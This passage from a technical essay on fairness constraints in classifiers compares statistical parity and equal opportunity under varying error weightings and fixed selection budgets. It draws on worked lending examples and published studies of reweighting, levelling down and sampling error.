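Several of these explanations could be true together, so changing the algorithm would be more informative than studying the records alone. Giving the statistical-parity weight only to missed positives would test whether false positives hold back the later stumps. Removing the fairness weights and imposing statistical parity through group thresholds would show whether the weak response depends on those weights. Training for 500 rounds would show whether 200 was too few.

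Iosifidis and colleagues have published their code and data, so these tests are feasible. Myasoedov, Nitti and colleagues provide an independent implementation in *fairness aware classification*, but it follows the 2019 paper, which covers only equalized odds. Someone would have to add the other two constraints to repeat the comparison with it.

The most direct extension would be to apply c during training. Iosifidis and colleagues still consider this promising, although their first attempt was unstable. Iosifidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues have developed a boosting method that changes class costs during training, and tested it on 27 imbalanced datasets against 12 other cost-sensitive methods. Balanced accuracy improved by 3.4% to 21.4%. That work addresses only class imbalance, so it is still unclear whether such costs would remain stable when combined with AdaFair's fairness weights.

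## What each constraint costs when the number of selections is held fixed

A fairness constraint can change both how many people a classifier selects and which people it selects, so comparing accuracy with and without the constraint mixes the two effects. In population 1 at c = 1, the lender selects 2,400 people without a constraint and 4,000 under statistical parity, and balanced accuracy falls from 84.7% to 76.1%. More than half of that drop comes from selecting more people. If the lender selected the 4,000 people with the highest class probabilities, balanced accuracy would be 79.4%. Selecting 2,000 from each group instead lowers it by another 3.3 points.

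How much accuracy the lender loses by choosing different people depends on how many places there are. With 2,400 places, statistical parity requires 1,200 selections from each group, so the lender has to replace 800 of group A's middle scorers with 800 low scorers from group B. As a result, the lender selects about 235 fewer high earners, and balanced accuracy falls by 11.1 points.

### Why the error weighting stops mattering

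If the number of selections is fixed, replacing a high earner with someone who is not one always adds one missed positive and one false positive. The number of positives lost therefore determines the loss in every common measure of accuracy. With N people in total:

loss in ordinary accuracy = 2 × positives lost / N

loss in balanced accuracy = positives lost / (2 × N × π × (1 − π))

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove more generally that among any set of classifiers that select the same share of people, the one that finds the most positives is best whatever the relative weight c of the two mistakes. This is true under statistical parity, equal opportunity or no constraint, so the ideal classifier changes with c only because the number of selections can change.

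*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for classifiers with an upper limit on selections. In most configurations tested, the limit determined the threshold, and changing the weights on competing ethical goals made little difference.

### Costs on six datasets

In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) measured how much each constraint reduces performance when the number of selections is fixed. They trained gradient boosting models on four tabular datasets and neural networks on two sets of images. For every selection rate from 1% to 100%, they selected the highest-scoring cases overall, then selected the same number under each constraint. Statistical parity only required selecting the same percentage of each group, starting with the highest scores. For equal opportunity, they used validation data to work out how to divide the selections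 between groups.

They measure each constraint's effect mainly as a loss in precision, the share of selected people who are positive. The table gives the average loss over all selection rates, in percentage points (SP is statistical parity and EO is equal opportunity). The losses in balanced accuracy are approximations derived from the published losses in recall (the true-positive rate) and ordinary accuracy.

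| Dataset | Base rate | Gap in base rates | Disadvantaged group's share | Precision loss, SP | Precision loss, EO | Balanced accuracy loss, SP | Balanced accuracy loss, EO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 24% | 19.5 | 33% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Compas | 52% | 24.6 | 60% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Dutch census | 48% | 29.9 | 50% | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Law | 89% | 19.8 | 16% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
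| CelebA | 21% | 29.8 | 39% | 6.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 14% | 4.0 | 32% | 0.1 | 0.0 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The positives are people with prestigious jobs in the Dutch census, students who pass the bar exam in Law, celebrities wearing earrings in CelebA, and images of skin cancer in Fitzpatrick17k. In Compas, the positives are defendants labelled low risk, which reverses the coding Iosifidis and colleagues used.

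Statistical parity reduced precision more than equal opportunity did on every dataset. Equal opportunity lowered balanced accuracy by 0.7 to 1 point on every dataset except Fitzpatrick17k, where the base rates are almost equal, while the loss under statistical parity varied much more. Law lost little precision, which Goethals and colleagues suggest may be because its disadvantaged group is small. It still lost more balanced accuracy under statistical parity than Adult did, because only 11% of the students fail the exam and each one wrongly selected has a large effect on the true-negative rate.

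These averages weight selection rates of 10% and 90% equally, though the losses at the two rates can differ greatly. On Adult, Compas, CelebA and Fitzpatrick17k, the precision loss was greatest at low selection rates. On the Dutch census it was greatest at medium rates, and on Law at high ones. When almost everyone or almost nobody is selected, few people can be swapped between the selected and unselected groups, so the losses in recall and ordinary accuracy must be small. Precision can still fall sharply at low rates because it is calculated over only the few people selected.

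The cost is the number of people who change places multiplied by the average drop in class probability at each exchange. Under statistical parity, the number of exchanges is

N × p_A × p_B × the gap in selection rates without the constraint

In population 1 with 2,400 places, the number of exchanges is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.32 = 800. The number is lower when the gap is smaller. It is also lower when one group is very small, because p_A × p_B is then close to zero.

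Goethals and colleagues confirmed both effects by modifying the Adult dataset. Reducing the difference in base rates reduced the performance lost under both constraints, especially under statistical parity. Removing women at random, which made the disadvantaged group smaller, also reduced both losses. So did adding noise to everyone's features, because a model that ranks people badly loses less performance when some of them change places.

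### Perfect classifiers and credit scores

A perfect classifier shows most clearly why statistical parity usually lowers precision more than equal opportunity does. Suppose the lender in population 3, where every class probability is 0 or 1, has 1,100 places, one for each high earner. Equal opportunity lets the lender select all the high earners. Statistical parity requires selecting 11% of each group, which means 440 people from group A and 660 from group B. Group B has only 300 high earners, so its other 360 places go to people who are not high earners, and precision falls from 100% to 67%.

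For any perfect classifier, equal opportunity costs nothing at any selection rate. The cost of statistical parity is greatest when the selection rate equals the overall base rate, where the loss in precision is

p_A × p_B × (π_A − π_B) / π

The maximum loss does not always equal the gap in base rates, although Goethals and colleagues state in a footnote that it does. In population 3, the gap is 15 points and the loss is 33. For CelebA, the two figures happen to be close, at 30 and 34 points.

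As a classifier improves, the loss from imposing equal opportunity eventually falls towards zero, while the loss from imposing statistical parity approaches the value given by the formula above. CelebA fits this pattern, with the most accurate model of the six (ROC-AUC 0.957) and the largest difference between the two constraints.

Hardt and colleagues found a large difference in a study of US credit scores. They used 301,536 scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups, and treated people who did not default on any account over the next 18 to 24 months as positives. Their hypothetical lender profits from a loan if the chance of no default is above 82%. A false positive therefore costs about 4.6 times as much as a missed positive, and τ is 0.82. The lender earned these shares of the maximum profit:

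| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of the profit, compared with 30.2% for statistical parity. But the lender could make a different number of loans under each rule, so these figures combine the effect of the rule with the effect of changing the number of loans. They also can't be compared with losses in accuracy, because a lender that makes no loans earns no profit, whereas a classifier that selects nobody can still have high accuracy.

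### When equal opportunity costs more

In population 2, which constraint costs more depends on the number of places. The table shows how many high earners the lender finds with 600 and with 2,400 selections:

| | Population 1, 600 places | Population 1, 2,400 places | Population 2, 600 places | Population 2, 2,400 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 480 | 1,020 | 480 | 1,020 |
| Statistical parity | 380 | 785 | 380 | 820 |
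| Equal opportunity | 480 | 1,020 | 415 | 770 |

With 2,400 places in population 2, the lender loses 250 high earners under equal opportunity and 200 under statistical parity. More than half of group B's high earners have low scores, so equal opportunity requires the lender to give group B 1,400 places to select 55% of them, compared with 1,200 under statistical parity.

Bachmat and Livni Navon show that equal opportunity can reduce the number of high earners a lender finds more than statistical parity does, even when base rates are equal, if the lender knows much more about one group than the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and 100 high earners, and there are 100 places. The lender can identify every high earner in group A but knows nothing about individuals in group B, so only one in ten of its selections there is a high earner. Without a constraint, the lender gives all the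 places to high earners in group A. Under statistical parity, it gives each group 50 places and finds 55 high earners. Equal opportunity requires ten selections in group B for every one in group A, so about 91 places go to group B and the lender finds only 18 high earners.

The loss grows as positives become rarer. With a base rate of 1% and 10 places, an unconstrained lender would find about 50 times as many high earners as one under equal opportunity, and Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this ratio has no upper limit. But when the two groups are the same size, a lender under statistical parity always finds at least half as many positives as an unconstrained one, because each group's best candidates still get half the places.

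One proposed variant of equal opportunity counts only the positives a group could reach if it received every place. In the example, there are 100 such positives in group A and 10 in group B. Selecting the same share of them in each group gives each group 50 places, the same as statistical parity.

Goethals and colleagues found the same tendency on the Adult dataset. When they added noise only to the disadvantaged group's features, the performance loss from both constraints grew, but much faster under equal opportunity.

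Hardt and colleagues presented this property as an advantage. Under equal opportunity, the lender earns less when it classifies a group badly, which gives it a reason to collect better data. That argument is weaker when the number of places is fixed, because part of the burden then falls on high earners in the other group, who lose their places and cannot improve the data.

An extreme result comes from Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*. They prove that for some populations, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity has higher ordinary accuracy than one that gives everybody the same prediction. Here the number of selections is free again. One of their examples, scaled up to 800 people, has these class probabilities:

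| | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 people at 75% | 200 people at 80% | 310 |
| Group B | 300 people at 45% | 100 people at 75% | 210 |

Selecting everyone predicts correctly for 65% of people. Without a constraint, rejecting group B's 300 lower scorers would raise accuracy to 68.8%. Rejecting 100 of them gains 10 correct predictions but rejects 45 of the group's 210 positives, or 21%. Equal opportunity then requires rejecting 21% of group A's positives too. This takes about 89 rejections and loses 44 correct predictions, so selecting everyone remains the best option under equal opportunity.

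Statistical parity does no better in this example, because it requires rejecting 100 people from group A for every 100 from group B, which loses 50 correct predictions and gains 10. The theorem shows that equal opportunity can greatly reduce accuracy, but it does not show that statistical parity would reduce it less. Pinzón and colleagues also rule out such cases when each group includes some people with class probabilities above 1/2 and some below. Group A in the example has nobody below 1/2.

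### When the training data are biased

The analysis so far assumes that the recorded classes are correct and the data complete. If either assumption fails, a constraint can improve accuracy on the true population, even though it can't improve the classifier's fit to the training data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity can improve accuracy in this way when positives from a disadvantaged group are missing from the data or recorded as negatives.

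Suppose each group has 1,800 people. In each group, the best classifier selects 900 people, of whom 600 are positive, and rejects 900, of whom 300 are positive. A random two thirds of group B's positives is missing from the training data. Of the 900 people the classifier should select in group B, only 200 positives and 300 negatives remain, so a learner that minimises ordinary error rejects them all, because this makes 100 fewer mistakes on the training data than selecting them all.

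Under equal opportunity, rejecting everyone in group B means rejecting everyone in group A too, which adds 300 mistakes, so the learner keeps the best classifier. That classifier still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data because it finds two thirds of the positives in each group, and removing positives at random doesn't change that share. Statistical parity would rule it out, because on the biased data it selects 50% of group A but only 42% of group B (500 of the remaining 1,200 people). This gap exists only in the training data.

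The case against statistical parity is weaker when positives are mislabelled instead of missing. Changing a label removes nobody from the data, so the best classifier still selects half of each group and therefore also satisfies statistical parity. Blum and Stangl nevertheless describe statistical parity as having similar limitations in this case.

The proof assumes that the groups truly have equal base rates and are equally hard to classify. It also requires group B to be small enough, or the bias mild enough, that group A's data outweigh the errors. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) reaches the same result by using separate thresholds for each group.

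Deliberate corruption has a different effect. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) considers an adversary who can change a small share α of the training data in any way. If the learner may randomise some predictions, the worst-case loss in accuracy is proportional to α under statistical parity, as it is without a constraint. Under equal opportunity it is proportional to the square root of α. Reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% would therefore cut the worst-case loss to a quarter under statistical parity but only to a half under equal opportunity. A group's true-positive rate depends only on its positives, so a few corrupted records can change it a lot.

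### Why a costly constraint can respond weakly

The amount by which a constraint lowers balanced accuracy at a fixed number of selections does not determine its response to c. In population 1, the lender selects 800 people under statistical parity at c = 0 and 4,000 at c = 1. Compared with selecting the same numbers without a constraint, statistical parity lowers balanced accuracy by 2.4 points at c = 0 and 3.3 points at c = 1. Because the loss occurs at both settings, most of it cancels out, and the response is only 0.9 points smaller.

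The number of selections matters more. Without a constraint, going from 800 to 4,000 selections would raise balanced accuracy by 8.3 points, whereas going from 600 to 2,400, as the lender does under equal opportunity, raises it by 15.3. The lender could also stop at 2,400 under statistical parity, but choosing different people lowers balanced accuracy the most at that number, by 11.1 points, so selecting too many people loses less. The loss from choosing different people therefore weakens the response indirectly, by pushing the lender towards a less useful number of selections.

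A constraint that greatly reduces performance can also respond strongly, as statistical parity does in population 3. Equal opportunity does the same in the example from Pinzón and colleagues. Without a constraint, the same classifier is best at c = 0 and c = 1, with a balanced accuracy of 66.5%. Under equal opportunity, the best classifier at c = 0 selects everyone and has a balanced accuracy of 50%, while the best at c = 1 reaches 58.5%. The constraint therefore lowers balanced accuracy by 16.5 points at c = 0 and 8 points at c = 1. The response is 8.5 points, compared with zero without a constraint and 6.9 under statistical parity.

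The weak response Iosifidis and colleagues found for AdaFair under statistical parity is therefore compatible with a large loss of balanced accuracy, but it is not evidence of one. On Adult, Goethals and colleagues found that statistical parity lowered balanced accuracy by only about 0.8 points more than equal opportunity did, while the estimated difference for AdaFair at c = 1 was 3 points. These figures do not conflict, because the first is an average over all selection rates and the second comes from a single classifier under each constraint. A direct test would adjust AdaFair's group thresholds so that it selects the same number of people under both constraints. Any remaining difference in balanced accuracy would come from which people it selects, and the part that disappeared would come from how many it selects.

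## What overall accuracy and the fairness gaps can hide

Ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy both pool the groups, so a new classifier can help one group and harm the other without changing either figure. The lender's original classifier finds 90 of the 150 high earners in group A and 20 of the 50 in group B. Suppose another classifier finds 82 and 28, with the same number of false positives. It still makes 150 mistakes in 2,000 predictions and finds 55% of all high earners, so accuracy stays at 92.5% and balanced accuracy at 75.8%. The equal-opportunity gap shrinks from 20 points to 1.3. On these three figures, the change looks like an improvement with no downside, but the new classifier misses 45.3% of the high earners in group A, up from 40%.

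When positives are few, a drop in the true-positive rate barely lowers accuracy, even if no gain offsets it. If group A's true-positive rate fell by 10 points and nothing else changed, the lender would miss 15 more high earners, but accuracy would fall by only 0.75 points.

### Weights for each group and class

Reweighting, a method that Kamiran and Calders introduced, gives each training example a weight that depends on both its group and its class:

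weight = share of the group × share of the class / share of that group and class together

The weights give every group the overall base rate. Positives are still as rare overall, so the method does not balance the classes.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* tested the method on simulated datasets of 10,000 people. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population and had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while group B's was always 10%. The researchers repeated each of the six combinations 3,000 times and trained six kinds of classifier with and without the weights.

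The largest harm occurred when group A was the minority and had the higher base rate. The share of positives that logistic regression missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8% in group A and fell from about 41% to 39% in group B. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 point, as it did for every classifier in every combination. Balanced accuracy would not have revealed the shift either. Group A had only a quarter of the positives, so its large loss and group B's small gain almost cancelled in the overall true-positive rate.

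The table shows how the harm to the group with the higher base rate depended on that group's size. The last column shows how much of the gap's narrowing came from this group's losses rather than the other group's gains.

| Share of the population | Shift in log-odds | Rise in missed positives | Extra missed positives per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowing due to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
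| 20% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For a logistic regression that includes group membership, the weights shift everyone's predicted log-odds in group a by

log-odds of π − log-odds of π_a

When group A is the minority with the higher base rate, π is 10.7% and π_A is 13.5%, so group A's shift is −0.26. Group B's is about +0.08. The smaller group gets the larger shift because the overall base rate is always closer to the larger group's.

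With the usual cut-off of 1/2, these shifts are equivalent to raising group A's threshold on the true class probability to about 0.57 and lowering group B's to 0.48. The two thresholds average 0.50 when weighted by group size, as statistical parity requires at c = 0. Reweighting therefore acts much like a statistical parity constraint, except that the base rates determine the size of the shift, whether or not it closes the gap, and here the shift closed only about half of the gap.

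The thresholds also explain why accuracy hardly changed. The people in group A who lost a positive prediction had class probabilities between 0.50 and 0.57, so only slightly more than half of them were positives. The published rates imply that the classifier selected 154 fewer people per 10,000 in group A, 82 of them positives and 72 negatives. The group therefore lost 82 correct predictions and gained 72, which lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

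Balanced accuracy has the same weakness at c = 1. If a learner combined these weights with full class weighting, each group's threshold would equal its own base rate, 13.5% in group A and 10% in group B. Everyone whose prediction changed would have a class probability close to π, and selecting or rejecting them hardly affects balanced accuracy. At both ends of the range, the measure the learner optimises is the one least affected by moving errors between groups near its threshold.

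Group A's missed positives increased by 3.9 to 6.2 points across the six classifiers. The decision tree was unusual because its two groups differed by only 0.3 points before reweighting, and the weights opened a gap of 4.3 points in the other direction.

The simulated labels were always correct, but real labels may not be. If doctors screen some groups less often for postpartum depression, the records will understate those groups' base rates, and raising their predicted risk may correct that error. The simulated features were also independent of group membership, so the results may differ when other features reveal a person's group.

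### Methods that change how many people are selected

Other methods for closing gaps can change the overall selection rate much more. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) applied seven of them to neural networks on five datasets. The table shows three of the methods on the Adult dataset. The balanced accuracies are estimated from the published accuracies, the selection rates and the base rate of 23.9%.

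| Method | Selection rate | Statistical-parity gap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 26.0 points | 80.6% | 74% |
| Fair representations | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 76.6% | 51% |
| Separate thresholds | 16.7% | 0.5 points | 79.3% | 66% |
| Reject option | 39.3% | 5.5 points | 72.8% | 74% |

The first method replaces the features with new ones that contain as little information about sex as possible. The resulting classifier selected almost nobody. ROC-AUC was 0.50 among women and 0.51 among men, so it ranked people within each sex almost at random. Neither the small parity gap nor the accuracy reveals this.

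The other two methods aim for statistical parity. One sets a separate threshold for each group. The other, the reject option, changes predictions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other group. Separate thresholds score 6.5 points higher on accuracy but about 7 points lower on balanced accuracy. This looks like the effect of raising c, but nobody changed an error weighting. The difference arises because the reject option selects more than twice as many people as separate thresholds do. The reject option also leaves a larger parity gap, so the comparison is not exact.

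Goethals and colleagues conclude that accuracies at such different selection rates are not comparable. They recommend comparing how well the methods rank people within each group, then setting thresholds to suit the application. That is sensible when the number of places is known in advance. In a study of error weighting, however, the change in selection rate is part of the effect, so researchers need to report it and keep it in some comparisons.

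### Who gains and who loses

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of eight methods on each group separately. They tested each method on 32 combinations of dataset, sensitive feature and model type, for a total of 256 cases, and ran each case 20 times. The better-off group's selection rate fell significantly in 52.0% of cases and rose in 7.4%. The other group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%.

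Reweighting, one of the eight methods, on average lowered the better-off group's selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the other group's from 34.8% to 38.5%. The better-off group's true-positive rate fell from 70.4% to 64.6%, while the other group's rose from 60.5% to 66.1%. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum and reserve "levelling down" for methods that harm every group. Under the broader definition, which covers any gap closed by making the better-off group worse off, about half of their cases involve some levelling down. Selection rates this high also mean that positives were not rare in most of these tasks, so the study is better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their size on imbalanced data.

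*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of student records, shows how badly dashboard figures can mislead. The researchers built a stand-in for a commercial system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programme in time. They applied six adjustments to its outputs and tested them on 42,138 students. A positive prediction means that the student is expected to succeed. About three quarters of students do, so the negative class is the rare one. A false positive is a struggling student who is predicted to succeed, so no adviser contacts them.

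One adjustment changed only 706 predictions, all for international students, and accuracy stayed within half a point of its original value. But the share of struggling international students predicted to succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. The method treated international students as disadvantaged because they were the smaller group, even though the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students.

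Another adjustment enforced equal opportunity between women and men. The gap in true-positive rates fell from 3.5 points to 0.3 because the method predicted success for almost everyone. The false-positive rate rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. Overall accuracy fell by less than 5 points, but balanced accuracy within each sex fell by 12 or 13 points.

A third adjustment aimed for statistical parity by setting each group's threshold so that about half its members received a positive prediction. The true-positive rate fell from 98.1% to 50.0% among international students and from 92.1% to 62.9% among domestic students. McConvey and colleagues describe this as equalising harm, but they chose the target of one half themselves. Statistical parity requires the groups to have equal selection rates but does not specify the rate, and 80% would have satisfied it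 with far less harm to both groups.

### Levelling down

*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals et al.) discusses an objection that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell raised in 2023. A fairness constraint compares groups but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a classifier can satisfy it by treating one group worse. In cancer screening, for example, enforcing equal opportunity may cause doctors to miss more cancers in one group than they otherwise would. The proposed alternative is to set a maximum level of harm for every group, such as the share of cancers missed, and let groups do better than that.

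Population 2 at c = 1 shows the problem. Without a constraint, the lender finds 85% of the high earners in group A and 42.5% of those in group B. Equal opportunity lowers group A's rate to 42.5%, which halves its correct selections, and leaves group B's rate unchanged.

Suppose the lender instead had to find at least 60% of the high earners in each group. It would keep group A at 85% and select 1,400 more people from group B to find the 70 high earners it needs there. Balanced accuracy would be 73.2%, compared with 69.0% under exact equality. Both groups would be better off on this measure, although the equal-opportunity gap would be 25 points.

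The 60% minimum requires 3,800 selections, whereas equal opportunity at c = 1 requires fewer than 1,000. If the number of places is fixed, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another, and the objection is much weaker. Goethals and colleagues prove that raising the minimum as far as a fixed number of places allows leads to equality. As long as one group is doing better than another, the lender can help the worst-off group by giving it some of the better-off group's places. With 3,800 places, the highest possible minimum in population 2 is about 67%, which is then the level for both groups. Raising the minimum from 60% to this level takes about 590 places from group A and reduces the total number of high earners found by about 147.

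The reply justifies taking places from the better-off group when the other group gets them, but not leaving places empty, which Goethals and colleagues also count as levelling down.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest a similar trade-off between extra selections and equality. They applied one of the eight methods only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. In 28 of 32 tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly from that of applying the method to everyone. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3, and the statistical-parity gap was significantly larger in half the tasks. When they raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate to match the other group's, accuracy was significantly lower in 24 tasks.

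The error weighting can determine whether a constraint levels up or down. In the version of population 1 where group A is 35% of the applicants, statistical parity levels down at c = 0, but at c = 1 it leaves group A's selection rate at 40% and raises group B's to match. Equal opportunity does the reverse in population 2, where it raises only group B's true-positive rate at c = 0 and levels down at c = 1. Comparing only the size of the gap at each c would miss both reversals, because the gap is zero in all four cases.

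### Sampling error

Measured gaps also contain chance variation, and rare positives affect the two constraints very differently. Suppose a test set has 5,000 people in a group, of whom 4% are positives. The true-positive rate depends on only 200 people, while the selection rate depends on all 5,000. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

true-positive rate near 50%: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 points

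selection rate near 10%: √(0.1 × 0.9 / 5,000) = 0.4 points

The standard error of the gap between two such groups is about 5 points for the true-positive rate and 0.6 points for the selection rate. Measuring the true-positive rate as precisely as the selection rate would take almost 14,000 positives, or about 350,000 people, in each group.

Chance variation also makes fair classifiers look unfair, because researchers usually report the absolute value of the gap. If the true gap were zero, the average measured gap would be about 0.8 standard errors, which in this example is 4 points for equal opportunity and half a point for statistical parity. A classifier can also look fairer than it is when a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap. That setting's gap will tend to be larger on new data.

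Sampling error in the measured gap matters for AdaFair, which adds that gap to its score when deciding how many stumps to keep. The validation data for KDD census would contain about 620 high-earning women and 2,280 high-earning men. If the true-positive rates were near 50%, the standard error of the equal-opportunity gap would be about 2.3 points, compared with roughly 0.3 points for the statistical-parity gap at a selection rate of 15%. Some of this error cancels when AdaFair compares candidates, because they all use the same validation data, but the choice is still likely to be noisier under equal opportunity.

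Very small groups can make the figures almost meaningless. The college's test data included 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded. Three of the adjustments raised this group's true-positive rate from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student.

The six fairness measures that Brzezinski and colleagues compared fall into three pairs. The gap in accuracy between groups is about as steady under class imbalance as the gap in selection rates. The gap in false-positive rates becomes unreliable when negatives are rare, just as the gap in true-positive rates does when positives are rare. The last pair, the gaps in how often positive and negative predictions are correct, was the least stable because the number of people these gaps depend on varies with the classifier's predictions.

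They also counted how often each measure is undefined. If a group has no positives, it has no true-positive rate, so the equal-opportunity gap is undefined. The statistical-parity gap is defined whenever both groups have members.

Brzezinski and colleagues recommend taking class imbalance into account when choosing a fairness measure. This is sound advice about measurement but a weak reason for choosing one constraint over another. A lender who cares whether high earners have the same chance of being selected in both groups learns little from a precise estimate of the selection-rate gap. A better way to deal with an imprecise estimate of the true-positive-rate gap is to use a larger test set, or one with more positives from each group. Oversampling positives at random within a group doesn't change its true-positive rate, but the selection rate must then be corrected for the true base rate.

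### Gaps that return on new data

A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image-recognition networks on CelebA and measured equalized odds on the training and test data. The gap between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error.

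In their theory, this comes from the number of training examples in each combination of class and group. The bound on the combined test error and unfairness includes a term for each combination that is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples. The lender's data have 150 high earners and 850 others in group A, and 50 high earners and 950 others in group B. If the classifier separates all four combinations equally well, the 50 high earners in group B account for almost half of the sum of these terms but only 2.5% of the applicants. Deng and colleagues therefore change the training loss so that the decision boundary lies further from the smaller combinations.

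The theory assumes that the network classifies every training example correctly, as large networks often can. This suggests that penalizing the two fairness gaps will have different effects. Such a network has a true-positive rate of 100% in each group, so its equal-opportunity gap is zero and a penalty on that gap has nothing to correct. Its statistical-parity gap equals the difference in base rates, so a penalty on that gap still has an effect.

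Simpler models on tabular data seem less vulnerable. The models in the study by Chen and colleagues had an average training error of 9%, so they were far from a perfect fit. The eight methods lowered the better-off group's selection rate in 144 of 256 cases on the training data and in 133 on the test data. These counts show that the direction of the changes usually carried over to the test data, but not that the gaps stayed as small there.

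### What to report at each weighting

A fair comparison of error weightings needs each group's selection rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate at every value of c, with a measure of uncertainty for each rate. It also needs the number of positives and negatives in each group. Readers can then calculate ordinary accuracy, balanced accuracy and both gaps, and see which group's errors changed.

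The table gives these rates for population 1, with standard errors for a test set of the same size. Group A has 1,000 high earners among 5,000 applicants, and group B has 200 among 5,000.

| Constraint | c | Group | Selection rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0 | A | 8.0% ± 0.4 | 32.0% ± 1.5 | 2.0% ± 0.2 |
| Statistical parity | 0 | B | 8.0% ± 0.4 | 85.0% ± 2.5 | 4.8% ± 0.3 |
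| Statistical parity | 1 | A | 40.0% ± 0.7 | 85.0% ± 1.1 | 28.8% ± 0.7 |
| Statistical parity | 1 | B | 40.0% ± 0.7 | 90.2% ± 2.1 | 37.9% ± 0.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | A | 10.0% ± 0.4 | 40.0% ± 1.5 | 2.5% ± 0.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | B | 2.0% ± 0.2 | 40.0% ± 3.5 | 0.4% ± 0.1 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | A | 40.0% ± 0.7 | 85.0% ± 1.1 | 28.8% ± 0.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | B | 8.0% ± 0.4 | 85.0% ± 2.5 | 4.8% ± 0.3 |

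At c = 1, group A's rates are identical under the two constraints, so the difference in balanced accuracy comes entirely from group B. Under statistical parity, raising c from 0 to 1 increases group B's true-positive rate by 5 points and its false-positive rate by 33 points. Balanced accuracy for the whole population combines this poor trade-off with a much better one in group A.

Researchers should also report the uncertainty of each change, which they cannot work out from the separate standard errors. They need the number of positives that each classifier finds and the other misses. Here, both classifiers are tested on the same 200 high earners in group B, and the second finds everyone the first found plus about 10 more. The standard error of the 5-point rise in the group's true-positive rate is therefore about 1.6 points. Treating the two estimates as independent would give 3.3 points,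 which would wrongly suggest that the rise could easily be chance.

If c affects training, comparing each group's ROC-AUC at every c would help show whether the weighting changed the ranking or only the thresholds. Researchers would also need to retrain the classifier several times, because the standard errors above account only for variation from the choice of test cases. Repeated random splits of one dataset, like the ten that Iosifidis and colleagues used for AdaFair, capture some of the variation from training. But the splits share many of the same people, so their results can understate how much the rates would vary on new data.
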